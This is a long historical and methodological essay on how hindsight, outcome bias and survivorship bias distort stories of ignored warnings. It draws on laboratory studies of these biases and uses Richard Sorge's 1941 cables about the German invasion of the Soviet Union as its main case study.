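# Hindsight and survivorship bias in histories of ignored warnings

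## How hindsight and survivorship shape the history of warnings

Histories of wars, industrial accidents and financial crashes often include someone whose warning of the disaster nobody in authority believed. One of the most famous was Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo who reported in 1941 that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union. Many were *insiders*, people whose place in an organisation gave them access to facts that outsiders lacked. Readers tend to conclude that the people in charge should have listened and that the next insider with bad news should be taken more seriously.

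Even if the lesson is sound, the story alone cannot support it, because it leaves out the other warnings officials received. A true warning usually arrived alongside others that gave the wrong date for the same attack, predicted a different attack, or predicted an unspecified disaster. Officials had to choose among them without knowing, as later readers do, which one was true. The value of a rule such as "believe insiders" therefore depends on how well it would have worked across all of those warnings.

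Three errors help produce the usual story of ignored warnings. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* is the mistake of judging a decision or a warning by how things turned out rather than by what people knew at the time. *Survivorship bias* is the mistake of drawing conclusions from only the cases that people remembered or preserved.

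Hindsight bias changes how a warning looks and survivorship bias changes which warnings people see, so correcting one does not correct the other. Suppose a historian could read each warning exactly as it looked on the day it arrived, but had only the files that an inquiry pulled out after a disaster. The sample would still consist mostly of warnings that proved right. A colleague who had the complete archive, including the wrong warnings, but knew what happened next would still find the true warnings clearer than they looked at the time.

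### Hindsight in the laboratory

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, found a way to measure hindsight bias by experiment. His 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, describes three experiments. In the first, students in Jerusalem and Beersheba read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know well: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, or one of two psychotherapy cases. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage, while four others also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had happened. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in light of the passage.

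For the Gurkha war, one set of students gave these average probabilities:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff could make 24 such comparisons across all the passages, and in all 24 people gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the proportional effect was greater for outcomes that had looked improbable beforehand, as most disasters do.

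The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students in one class who had read no ending rated it 4.28. Classmates who had read that the British won rated it 5.78, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. The ending affected how important the fact seemed, and knowing what happened next can affect how important a warning in an old file seems.

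Some of this revision could be honest learning. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If two reds and two blues have been drawn and the fifth ball is blue, it is reasonable to think that the chance of blue had been a little above 50 per cent all along. Fischhoff therefore changed the question in his other two experiments. He gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points too high on average, which was not significantly less than before. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had never seen an ending, and the excess was 8.7 points. Honest learning cannot excuse these errors, since the task was to set the new information aside. The last version is close to the job of a juror or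 a commission of inquiry, who must judge how foreseeable something was to somebody else.

The size of the effect in this task is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations and a value near 0.5 counts as medium. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. But Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers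 have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. The bias probably exists, but ten percentage points is a poor guide to how far any real historian exaggerates.

Fischhoff and Beyth studied hindsight in people's memories of their own predictions. In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, students in Israel estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Students also estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of his trip to the Soviet Union that May. Between two weeks and several months later, in a follow-up that nobody had mentioned to them, the same students were asked to recall their original estimates and then to say which of the events they thought had happened.

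About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 per cent remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which was too few to rule out chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may not notice non-events very much.

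Hindsight can also distort the memories of people who issued warnings. Someone who thought a disaster was 30 per cent likely may, after it happens, sincerely remember thinking it was 50 per cent likely. This is a reason to prefer what a person wrote at the time to their later account.

### Judging the decision by the result

Hindsight bias makes people misjudge how likely an outcome was. Even when they have the probabilities exactly right, they can still misjudge the merit of a decision because of how it turned out, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated this by stating the probabilities in the question. They asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop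 working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

Over seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. It might have been larger if the same students had not rated both versions of each case, since many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey also tried gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. A man gave up a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the cautious choice, taking the certain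 $200, lower when the gamble would have won (9.3) than when it would have lost (15.1).

This result has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, an effect of d = 1.10. When the patient made the decision, the effect was d = 0.77. The study tested a single scenario, so its figures are weak evidence of how strong the bias is in other situations.

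Outcome bias distorts judgements of both the people who dismiss warnings and the people who give them. An official who dismisses a warning with a 2 per cent chance of being right, because the precaution would be ruinously expensive, may have decided well, but will look foolish in the one case in fifty when the warning proves correct. Someone who made a wild guess that happened to be right will seem to have had foresight. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can still be useful evidence for an observer who does not know what the decision-maker knew. A disaster can therefore justify an inquiry, but it cannot by itself determine what the inquiry should conclude.

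Hindsight bias and outcome bias can be hard to tell apart in practice. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, describe a case that may have involved both. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that had killed about 300 people. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. Bernstein and colleagues interpret the verdict as hindsight bias, in which the judges thought the group should have known more than anyone did. But a court could also have judged the probability of an earthquake correctly and still punished the group for the deaths, which would have been outcome bias. Correcting for hindsight bias requires reconstructing how the evidence looked beforehand, whereas the test for outcome bias is whether the decision made sense given that probability.

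Telling people about these biases does not seem to remove them. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, seven of the last eight students said that outcomes should not count in judging a decision, but all seven showed the bias anyway. Aiyer and colleagues found the same among the 44 people in their sample who held that view. For hindsight bias, Fischhoff (1976) ran a more direct test in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, using general-knowledge questions from almanacs and encyclopedias. People who saw a question with its answer overestimated how well they would have done without it. Neither urging them to think more carefully nor explaining the bias and how to avoid it had an appreciable effect.

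*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reaches the same conclusion, that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might do some good. The 1976 report had already proposed one such exercise, asking oneself, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?" Fischhoff admitted that he had no evidence that it worked.

### Signals and noise

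Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of military intelligence, had found the same problem in the archives before psychologists measured it. Her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examines why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that was reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages. She explains the surprise by distinguishing signals from noise. A *signal* is evidence that points to a particular danger, and *noise* is the surrounding information that is irrelevant, misleading or points somewhere else.

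In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, cabled Washington a rumour from the Peruvian envoy that Japan would begin a war with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. American naval intelligence told the Pacific Fleet that it did not believe the rumour. The cable seemed prophetic after the attack that December, but it had reported third-hand gossip, and in the months after it was sent other evidence pointed to Japanese moves against Southeast Asia or the Soviet Far East.

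Nobody could have sorted these messages into signals and noise at the time, because that required knowing which attack was coming. If Japan had struck only to the south, Grew's cable would have been noise. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In a later introduction to his early work, *Hindsight bias*, he credits her with showing in detail how people came to blame Admiral Husband Kimmel, the commander at Pearl Harbor, for missing signals buried in noise. Wohlstetter concluded that governments must make plans that work without certainty, a theme the political scientist Richard Betts later developed.

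Even in evidence as noisy as she describes, some officials may have missed what a careful reader would have caught, and "it was all noise" is a convenient defence for them. Her distinction gives investigators a reason to examine the surrounding messages before assigning blame, though they may still end up assigning it.

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), connected the psychology to the history of intelligence in a book published by the agency's in-house research centre, the Center for the Study of Intelligence. He argued that hindsight distorts the views of three groups. Analysts, who write the reports, overestimate how accurate their past judgements were. Heuer cited the Nixon study as evidence and added that it fits the experience of analysts, who rarely seem, or let themselves seem, very surprised by events. Policymakers, who read the reports, underestimate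 how much they learned from them, just as Fischhoff's quiz-takers thought they would have known the answers. Those who review an intelligence failure afterwards overestimate how easy the event was to foresee.

A minister who reads a report may therefore think it contained little new, while a commission that retrieves the same report after a disaster may think it contained everything anyone needed. Neither reaction is a good measure of the report's value when it arrived.

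### Four things that can happen to a warning

A danger may be real or not, and people may act on a warning of it or not. That gives four combinations:

| | People acted on the warning | People did not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | Harm averted or reduced, often with little to show for it | **Disaster after an ignored warning: the cell that popular histories fill** |
| **The danger was not real** | Wasted precautions and some loss of trust | Nothing happened, and people forgot the warning |

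The other three cells are hard to fill because little prompts anyone to look for cases. As Baron and Hershey remark, we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. The left-hand column is also difficult because false alarms are hard to identify. A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that was not there, but from outside it can look identical to a warning of a real danger that someone averted or that came later than predicted. If engineers lower a reservoir because a colleague says that the dam is cracking, no flood follows, whether or not the colleague was right.

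Filling all four cells requires a *pool of warnings*, meaning all warnings of a given kind, collected by a rule that ignores whether they came true. The pool could be every written warning of an attack that reached the ministry in a given ten years, but not "the warnings that the ministry should have heeded", because choosing those depends on knowing what happened later. The *base rate* is the share of the pool that turned out to concern a real danger. If the ministry received 200 warnings and 10 of them concerned real attacks, the base rate is 5 per cent. Readers cannot work out that figure from a book that describes only those 10.

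Some warnings deserve more attention than the base rate suggests because of their content. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose that 60 per cent of the ministry's true warnings named a date for the attack, and so did 20 per cent of the false ones. The likelihood ratio of a named date is then 60 divided by 20, or 3. In the pool of 200, 6 true warnings and 38 false ones would name a date. A warning that names a date would still probably be wrong, but its chance of being right would be 6 in 44, or about 14 per cent, which is nearly three times the base rate.

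Survivorship bias can also mislead historians about which sources to trust. A historian who studies only the true warnings may notice that most of them named a date and conclude that a date is the mark of a good source. Testing that conclusion requires knowing how often wrong warnings named a date too. If 60 per cent of each group did, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the date is worthless as evidence. Likewise, a source's rank, courage or record of being right before is not a reason for belief until someone has checked how often the people who were wrong had it too.

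Judging afterwards which warnings were right requires *resolution criteria*, which state in advance what would count as the warning proving right or wrong, and by when. "An attack on the fleet before the end of the year" includes such criteria. A warning like "We are heading for catastrophe" is so vague that whoever gave it can claim success after almost any misfortune.

A probability of 14 per cent also doesn't settle what to do. That depends on the *action threshold*, the probability of danger above which a given precaution is worth taking. This threshold is much lower for extra patrol flights than for a pre-emptive war. Precautions against dangers that never appear also lead to the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond less to a new warning because earlier ones came to nothing.

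## Rebuilding what a warning said before the event: Sorge in 1941

Before anyone can count old warnings or grade them, they have to know what each one said when it arrived. Popular histories are a poor guide, because a warning that came true tends to lose its hedges and its wrong dates as people retell it. A historian can rebuild the original in five steps:

1. Collect documents written before the event, such as cables, minutes, letters and diary entries.
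2. Set aside everything written afterwards, including the memoirs of people who were there. Later accounts can suggest where to look, but they cannot establish what a message said.
3. List every message the source sent on the subject, including those that missed.
4. Copy the exact wording, with its hedges, and note where the source got the information.
5. Add what else the recipient was reading at the time.

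The cables from Richard Sorge that historians have published are less exact than the popular version of his warnings. In that version, he told Moscow that Germany would attack on 22 June 1941, which it did, and Stalin ignored him. Sorge's warnings are a good test of this method because the popular version is so precise.

Sorge was a German communist, born in Baku, who worked for Soviet military intelligence. He arrived in Tokyo in 1933 under cover as a newspaper correspondent and befriended Eugen Ott, a German officer who became ambassador to Japan in 1938. Sorge was an insider at the embassy but not in Berlin, so he learned of German plans from Ott and from officers and couriers passing through Tokyo.

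### What Sorge told Moscow

For decades historians relied mainly on the files of the Japanese police and prosecutors, who arrested Sorge in October 1941. Russian archives began to release his cables around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2019 the researcher Andrey Fesyun published a large collection of the correspondence between Sorge and Moscow. The historian Shimizu Ryotaro describes the collection in a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS).

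The evidence is better for some messages than for others. For June 1941, Shimizu's Japanese-language study *The Northern Advance and the Sorge Spy Ring* cites Fesyun's collection directly. *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups*, an article on the Russian military website Military Review, quotes a May message in rough English translation. For earlier months, Oleson's *Richard Sorge* (2024), an article in a journal for former American intelligence officers, gives summaries drawn from other writers. *June (before June 22)*, from Russia's Presidential Library, lists a telegram from Tokyo dated 20 June by title only. The title does not name the sender, who was probably Sorge.

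| Date | What the message said | Hedge, and where the information came from | Evidence for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany could soon attack the Soviet Union | "Could"; no date | Summary in Oleson |
| April 1941 | German invasion plans are complete | From the senior German military attaché | Summary in Oleson |
| About 21 May | War may begin at the end of May; Germany has 150 divisions facing the Soviet Union | The danger may pass for this year; from diplomatic couriers | Quoted in Military Review |
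| 30 May or 1 June | Germany will attack in the second half of June | Ott is 95 per cent sure | Oleson (30 May); Shimizu, from Fesyun (1 June) |
| 1 June | War will begin on 15 June | From Erwin Scholl, a German officer on his way from Berlin to Thailand | Shimizu, from Fesyun |
| 20 June | War is inevitable | Unknown | Title in the Presidential Library's list |

This is only a small part of the more than 600 messages Sorge's ring sent over the years, but it is enough to change the story. Later accounts often keep the 150 divisions from the May message and omit the rest, including the forecast Sorge passed on that war might come within days or not at all that year. That forecast was consistent with an attack in late May or no attack in 1941, but not with the actual invasion on 22 June.

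The June messages were much more accurate. They predicted an attack in the second half of June, which was right, and also gave the date of 15 June, which was a week early. The famous 95 per cent certainty was Ott's, not Sorge's, and Ott was relying on what Berlin had told him. Scholl also said that the Soviet forces facing the German left wing were badly placed.

Moscow did not always receive what Sorge had written. In Military Review's version of the May message, the 150 divisions belong to nine army corps, or almost 17 divisions each, far too many for a corps. Moscow noticed, and on 17 June it received a clarification, apparently from Sorge, that he had plainly written "armies". He sent his messages in English, and his radio operator, Max Clausen, enciphered them. Oleson adds that Clausen had lost his enthusiasm for the work and had begun to shorten the reports. Historians therefore need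 Sorge's drafts to judge him, and the Russian text that reached Moscow to judge Stalin.

An official in Moscow marked the cable of 1 June for a list of Sorge's doubtful and misleading reports, but headquarters also asked Sorge for more detail from better sources. On 2 June it asked the military attaché at the Soviet embassy in Tokyo to check the information. Oleson reports a similar note, "doubtful material", on the warning of 1940. This may be a different note, or he may have misdated the same one.

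To judge how reliable Sorge was in general, the list has to continue after the invasion. On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders met before the emperor to decide whether to join the war against the Soviet Union. The next day Sorge sent Moscow a report from three sources:

- The German military attaché had told him that Japan would attack Vladivostok and Khabarovsk within five weeks.
- His best Japanese source, the journalist Ozaki Hotsumi, expected Japan to go to war within six weeks, though he also reported that it meant to keep its neutrality pact with Moscow and was sending three divisions south to Saigon.
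- The painter Miyagi Yotoku reported that Japan was reinforcing its troops in the north.

Japan did not attack the Soviet Union. After his arrest, Sorge told prosecutors that he had believed from the start that the meeting had put the south first, and that he had radioed this to Moscow. Shimizu compared the testimony with the cable and found the testimony inaccurate. When Miyagi told Sorge later that July that Singapore was Japan's main target, Sorge replied that people would call him a madman if he sent that. His correct report that there would be no attack that year came only in mid-September. Sorge may have been shaping his story for the prosecutors, or he may have misremembered, as the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment did.

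### How 22 June entered the record

The Soviet government denied for two decades that Sorge had worked for it, so others made his reputation first. Charles Willoughby, the American intelligence chief in occupied Japan, wrote in a book of the early 1950s that Sorge's reports on Japan had let Stalin bring divisions from Siberia to save Moscow. A Japanese-language commentary from NIDS argues that Willoughby mainly wanted to expose Americans who had helped the Soviets, such as the journalist Agnes Smedley. In 1951 an American columnist claimed to know of a secret confession in which Sorge said he had warned Moscow about Pearl Harbor. Nobody else has ever seen this confession, but a French-Japanese film of 1961, *Qui êtes-vous, Monsieur Sorge?*, shows him sending that warning.

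The film helped change Soviet policy. Its leading actress, Kishi Keiko, recalled that the Soviet ambassador in Paris sent a copy straight to Nikita Khrushchev, who asked why nobody was showing it. Khrushchev had spent years attacking Stalin's record, and the story of a spy whom Stalin had disbelieved was useful to him. In September 1964 a Japanese newspaper relayed an article from the Communist Party's paper that acknowledged Sorge and said Stalin had ignored his warning of the attack.

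The KGB then wrote a report on him. Kovacevic found a copy among the papers of a Russian general (*Richard Sorge and KGB General Kondrashev's Mystification*, 2024). It is 16 pages long and dated 2 November 1964. Two officers, Sergey Kondrashev and E. Dryakhlov, signed it, and the KGB's deputy head, Nikolay Zakharov, approved it. Sorge became a Hero of the Soviet Union that month.

Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who later brought his notes to the West, described what was very probably the same report, which Zakharov had ordered after the KGB showed its staff the film. According to the English summary of Mitrokhin's *The Richard Zorge Case* (2007), the KGB credited Sorge with reporting in May 1941 that 150 divisions stood near the border and that the offensive would begin on 22 June. The troop figure matches the May message, but that message put the attack at the end of May, and none of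 the messages in the table gives 22 June.

The summary is itself weak evidence, since it describes Mitrokhin's notes on a report written 23 years after the event. The KGB officers may have taken the date from the press campaign that autumn, or someone may have added it later. Kondrashev was also not a careful witness. In old age he told an American friend that the heads of both intelligence services had approved the report and that the Politburo had received it, but Kovacevic found only Zakharov's approval.

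Later accounts have added details about the date. An article on the website Global Village Space says that Sorge sent a microfilm in March that put the invasion in mid-June, and that he reported on 15 May that it would start between 20 and 22 June. Such accounts may be partly true, but under the procedure they can't be used as evidence until someone finds the cable.

Documents published since 2017 have made it harder to defend the claim that Sorge reported the exact date, 22 June. That year the military historian Mikhail Alekseev published two volumes on Sorge's work in Japan. Kulanov and Sharova (2022), in *New Aspects of "The Case of Richard Sorge"*, call his trilogy on Sorge the fullest and most important work on the subject. According to their English abstract, the new documents settle whether Sorge reported the exact date, but the article never gives the answer. The cables that Shimizu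 cites from Fesyun's collection give 15 June and the second half of June. Kato (2023), a Japanese historian of the case, noted in slides for a talk that specialists still disagree slightly about the value of the 1941 cables. But the evidence for 22 June consists of later retellings, not the cables that support the vaguer forecasts.

### What else was reaching Moscow

Sorge was one of many people sending warnings, and the next table adds forecasts from other sources. *Stalin's Blindness*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes the two earliest. The May forecast is in Military Review, and the Presidential Library's list includes the report from Sofia by title. The rest come from archival texts quoted in *A. Ya. Vyshinsky and the Soviet Doctrine of International Law* (2025), a study by the Russian legal historian Tomsinov.

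| Date of report | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 1940 | "Ariets", an agent in Berlin | Hitler will "resolve problems in the east" next spring |
| 26 March 1941 | Soviet military mission, Bucharest | Attack in two or three months |
| 19 May | "Costa", an agent | Serious military action against Ukraine in early July |
| 16 June | Soviet military intelligence, Berlin | Persistent talk at the German high command of an attack on 22–25 June |
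| 18 June | British ambassador, in London | Most British ministers expect Hitler to demand large concessions or war within two or three weeks |
| 20 June | Soviet military intelligence, Sofia | A clash is possible on 21 or 22 June |
| 21 June | British ambassador, in London | Attack around 29 June |

Somebody reading these in order would have seen the predicted date move from spring to the end of May, to early July and back to June. The last British forecast shows why the exact text matters. On 21 June Stafford Cripps, Britain's ambassador to the Soviet Union, was in London and called on Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador there. Cripps said he had expected the attack the next day, but that Hitler seemed to have put it off until the following Sunday, the 29th. Maisky wrote both dates in his diary. His cable to Moscow gave only the 29th and his view that an attack was very unlikely. It went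 out at 11 a.m. on 22 June, hours after the invasion had begun. A historian who had only the diary could easily report that Britain had given Moscow the right day.

A correct date can also be luck. ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, an index of captured German diplomatic papers, includes a telegram of 24 April in which the German naval attaché in Moscow reported that the British ambassador, Cripps, was predicting war on 22 June. If the rumour was accurate, Cripps predicted the right date before Hitler settled on it on 30 April. Two months later, Cripps had persuaded himself that the prediction was wrong.

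German deception added to the confusion. Germany could not hide an army of that size, so it gave innocent explanations for the troops' presence. Stine (1974), in a review of *Codeword Barbarossa*, describes an early cover story that the troops were on manoeuvres to prepare for an invasion of Britain. Two letters from Hitler to Stalin, published in Russian sources, state that the troops had moved east to escape British bombing and promise on his honour as head of state not to attack. Some historians may doubt that the letters are genuine.

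The most effective story was that Hitler would present demands before he fought. According to an account reposted by the website Weapons and Warfare, it worked so well because it explained the troops' presence without requiring a war and implied that Stalin would have time to negotiate. The story had spread far beyond intelligence services. *German Denial*, a New Zealand newspaper item from June 1941 on Papers Past, reported a German statement that no invasion had begun, then gave the terms of an alleged ultimatum. An American diplomatic telegram from 1941, published by the US State Department, passed on a report that Hitler would seize the Baku oilfields only if Moscow refused to make a pact with Japan. The sender described "a flood of rumors" and thought this was the only report of a possible invasion that seemed at all authentic.

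On the morning of 21 June Georgi Dimitrov, who ran the Communist International, telephoned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, about the rumours of war. Molotov told him that the situation was unclear and that "a major game" was under way. Dimitrov recorded the call in his diary, and the entry is good evidence that the Soviet leadership still expected some kind of bargaining less than a day before the attack.

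### Why uncertain dates do not excuse Stalin

Historians have explained the surprise of the German invasion in different ways. Barton Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) lists 84 warnings that probably reached Soviet intelligence and argues that German deception made them ineffective. On this view, Germany deliberately created most of the noise around the true warnings, unlike in Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor.

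Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion* gives more weight to diplomacy and to Stalin's own theories. Anderson (2000) called it the first study of Soviet decisions in this period to rest on thorough research in both Soviet and western archives. According to *Hitler's ideal war weapon*, a review in Times Higher Education, Gorodetsky describes contradictory intelligence and a belief in Moscow that Berlin was split between a war party and a peace party. The German ambassador in Moscow did want peace, but he had no influence on Hitler. Gorodetsky also argues that Stalin put his troops close to the border as a show of force. His earlier *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion* (1989) argued against the rival theory that Stalin was about to attack Germany.

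David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, blamed Stalin in *What Stalin Knew* (2005). He reviewed the intelligence Stalin received and concluded that it was good enough. Steury (2006), reviewing the book for a CIA journal, agreed with that verdict but thought Murphy too ready to count every report as a warning. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, did not necessarily mean an attack on the Soviet Union. Steury also understood why Stalin distrusted Churchill and Roosevelt when they tried to warn him.

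These accounts are more compatible than they look. Whaley explains why the false picture was convincing, and Gorodetsky explains why it convinced Stalin in particular. Neither shows that Stalin lacked good reason to prepare. The accounts differ most over how much a reasonable reader could have learned from the same files. Murphy has the better case there, for reasons that do not depend on anyone having given the correct invasion date.

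By mid-June the reports differed about the date but mostly agreed that something would happen within weeks. A general may need to know the day to decide whether to launch his own attack, but not to decide whether to disperse his aircraft, because dispersal is as useful on the 15th as on the 29th. Stine notes that the Germans caught thousands of Soviet aircraft on the ground. The Presidential Library lists a Soviet decree of 20 June, two days before the attack, on camouflaging aircraft and airfields, so the government thought the measure worth taking.

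The German army on the border was also evidence, whatever the spies said. On 16 June the British Foreign Office gave Maisky an estimate of 115 German divisions in Poland, Romania, Finland and northern Norway, with details of their movements since April. Sorge had reported 150 divisions, and Costa had reported 120 in Poland with 200 expected on the border by the end of June. These figures conflict, but even the lowest is enormous. According to Tomsinov, the British figures shook Maisky, and he sent them on without his usual scepticism.

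Military Review's article raises a serious objection, because it compares Soviet intelligence summaries with German records and finds that the summaries had the wrong units in the wrong places. At the end of May, Soviet intelligence believed that twelve German tank divisions and eight or nine motorised ones were near the border, not counting Romania. The article finds only two tank divisions there and no motorised ones. Most of the armour came up later, and Soviet intelligence did not detect the arrival of the tank groups' headquarters. Its total for German divisions was about right, but only by coincidence. If the article is correct, these errors give Soviet commanders a good excuse for defending the wrong places. They are a weaker excuse for not being on alert, since the errors at the end of May made the force on the border look more dangerous than it yet was.

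Hitler would have needed the troops whether he wanted war or concessions, so their presence alone could not show which he intended. Other reports were better evidence. According to the Berlin message of 16 June, the Germans had prepared propaganda for Russian regions and had assigned two officials to a propaganda department on the staff of an "Eastern Front". On 18 June the Soviet security chief told Stalin that German embassy staff were leaving Moscow in large numbers with their families and luggage. A thorough bluff might include all of these steps, but an invasion required far more of them than a bluff did. An ultimatum could also end in war if Stalin refused it, so even someone who fully believed that Hitler planned one had reason to prepare.

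Stalin's best defence is that preparation risked giving Germany a pretext for war. Because he feared this, he let German aircraft fly deep into Soviet territory. Full mobilisation might well have looked like a threat. But he could have taken many smaller steps, and some of them, such as camouflaging airfields, would not have threatened anybody.

Stalin was also partly responsible for the confusion in his files. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence in 1941, writes in his memoir *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Espionage History Archive, 2015) that Moscow recalled almost all its foreign station chiefs in 1938 and 1939 and punished many of them. Kołakowski, a Polish historian, adds that headquarters lacked experienced analysts and that Stalin, wary of provoking Berlin, had ordered less spying on Germany. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence who insisted on telling Stalin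 the truth, lost his post in July 1940 and was executed in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, prospered while suppressing or altering reports that did not fit Stalin's views.

The purges also harmed Sorge. Yan Berzin, who had recruited him to military intelligence, died in them. Other arrested officers, under torture, named almost every colleague they knew as an accomplice, including Sorge. Suspicion of his cables in 1941 therefore came partly from false confessions that Stalin's police had extracted.

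According to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book, Soviet military intelligence stations in Eastern Europe also passed false reports to Moscow. Stalin was right that his intelligence contained disinformation, but his mistake, according to the Weapons and Warfare account, was to apply that label to "whatever he chose not to believe". Given the uncertainty about dates, there was probably no precise warning from Sorge for Stalin to ignore, but he was still at fault for leaving his forces exposed to an army that he knew was there.

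### How a rebuilding can go wrong

The most common danger is an incomplete archive. Murphy worked from three published selections of Soviet documents. The KGB file on Sorge's rehabilitation had 388 pages, and Kovacevic found no more than 35 of them. Someone who publishes a selection to honour a spy, or to discredit Stalin, has little reason to include the spy's mistakes.

Historians' accounts of what Moscow thought of Sorge after the invasion depend heavily on which documents they have. In 1992 researchers for the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported a cable of 10 July 1941 on which a senior intelligence officer had written that the information could be trusted, given the source's abilities and the accuracy of his earlier reports. Fesyun's collection lacks that cable but includes a memorandum by Konstantin Kolganov, then in effect the acting head of military intelligence, on the reasons for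 distrusting Sorge politically. The cable suggests that the invasion had restored Sorge's credit, but a reader with only Fesyun's collection would conclude that Moscow still distrusted him. Officers in the same building may have disagreed. Shimizu gives more weight to the memorandum, because senior officials circulated it among themselves.

Retellings can also put real events in an order that makes a better story. The Washington Examiner's article quotes the Berlin warning of September 1940 and the Bucharest warning of March 1941, then says that Stalin reacted by getting rid of Proskurov. Stalin had dismissed Proskurov in July 1940, before either warning arrived.

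People who set out to correct a legend also make mistakes, usually by overstating the doubt. In May 1941 Moscow changed Sorge's code name from Ramsay to Inson. Kulanov and Sharova report that documents in Alekseev's volumes show a general reorganisation that spring, in which nearly every Soviet military intelligence officer abroad got a new code name. Moscow did distrust Sorge, but many writers have mistakenly taken his new code name as a sign of it.

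Sorge gave Moscow useful information even though he did not name 22 June. Three weeks before the invasion, he reported that the German ambassador was almost certain it would come in the second half of June, which it did. His superiors had reason to check that report against his forecast of an invasion at the end of May, which had just proved wrong. In September 1964 Golikov, who had headed military intelligence when an official there marked the June cable as doubtful, proposed bringing Sorge's remains to Moscow for burial with full honours.

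## Counting the warnings that history left out

Sorge has had biographers because Germany did invade. An agent who reported an attack that never came, with equal confidence, would have had few. Even Whaley's list of 84 warnings covers only one invasion, which he studied because it happened. Finding out how often such warnings are right requires counting all of them, including the false ones.

Before looking up any outcomes, the researcher should decide which warnings to include, what period to cover, and what would make a warning right. For example, the pool could be every written safety concern that employees sent to the regulator from 2015 to 2019. The period must end early enough for the dangers to have had time to appear. The researcher must also decide whether to count concerns, letters or people, since one letter can raise three concerns and one person can send thousands of letters.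 Warnings that nobody can judge should stay in the pool as a separate category. Most of them will be vague, and removing them would make the pool look more reliable than it was for the officials who had to read it.

### The arithmetic of the missing warnings

Imagine that a researcher follows such a rule and finds 1,000 warnings from insiders, 50 of them about real dangers. Officials acted on 400 and ignored 600:

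| | Danger was real | Danger was not real | Total | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials acted | 20 | 380 | 400 | 5% |
| Officials ignored the warning | 30 | 570 | 600 | 5% |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

The 30 real dangers that officials ignored became disasters, and those cases get inquiries and books. Of the insiders who were ignored, 5 per cent were right, but a reader who knows only those 30 cases will think that ignored insiders are always right.

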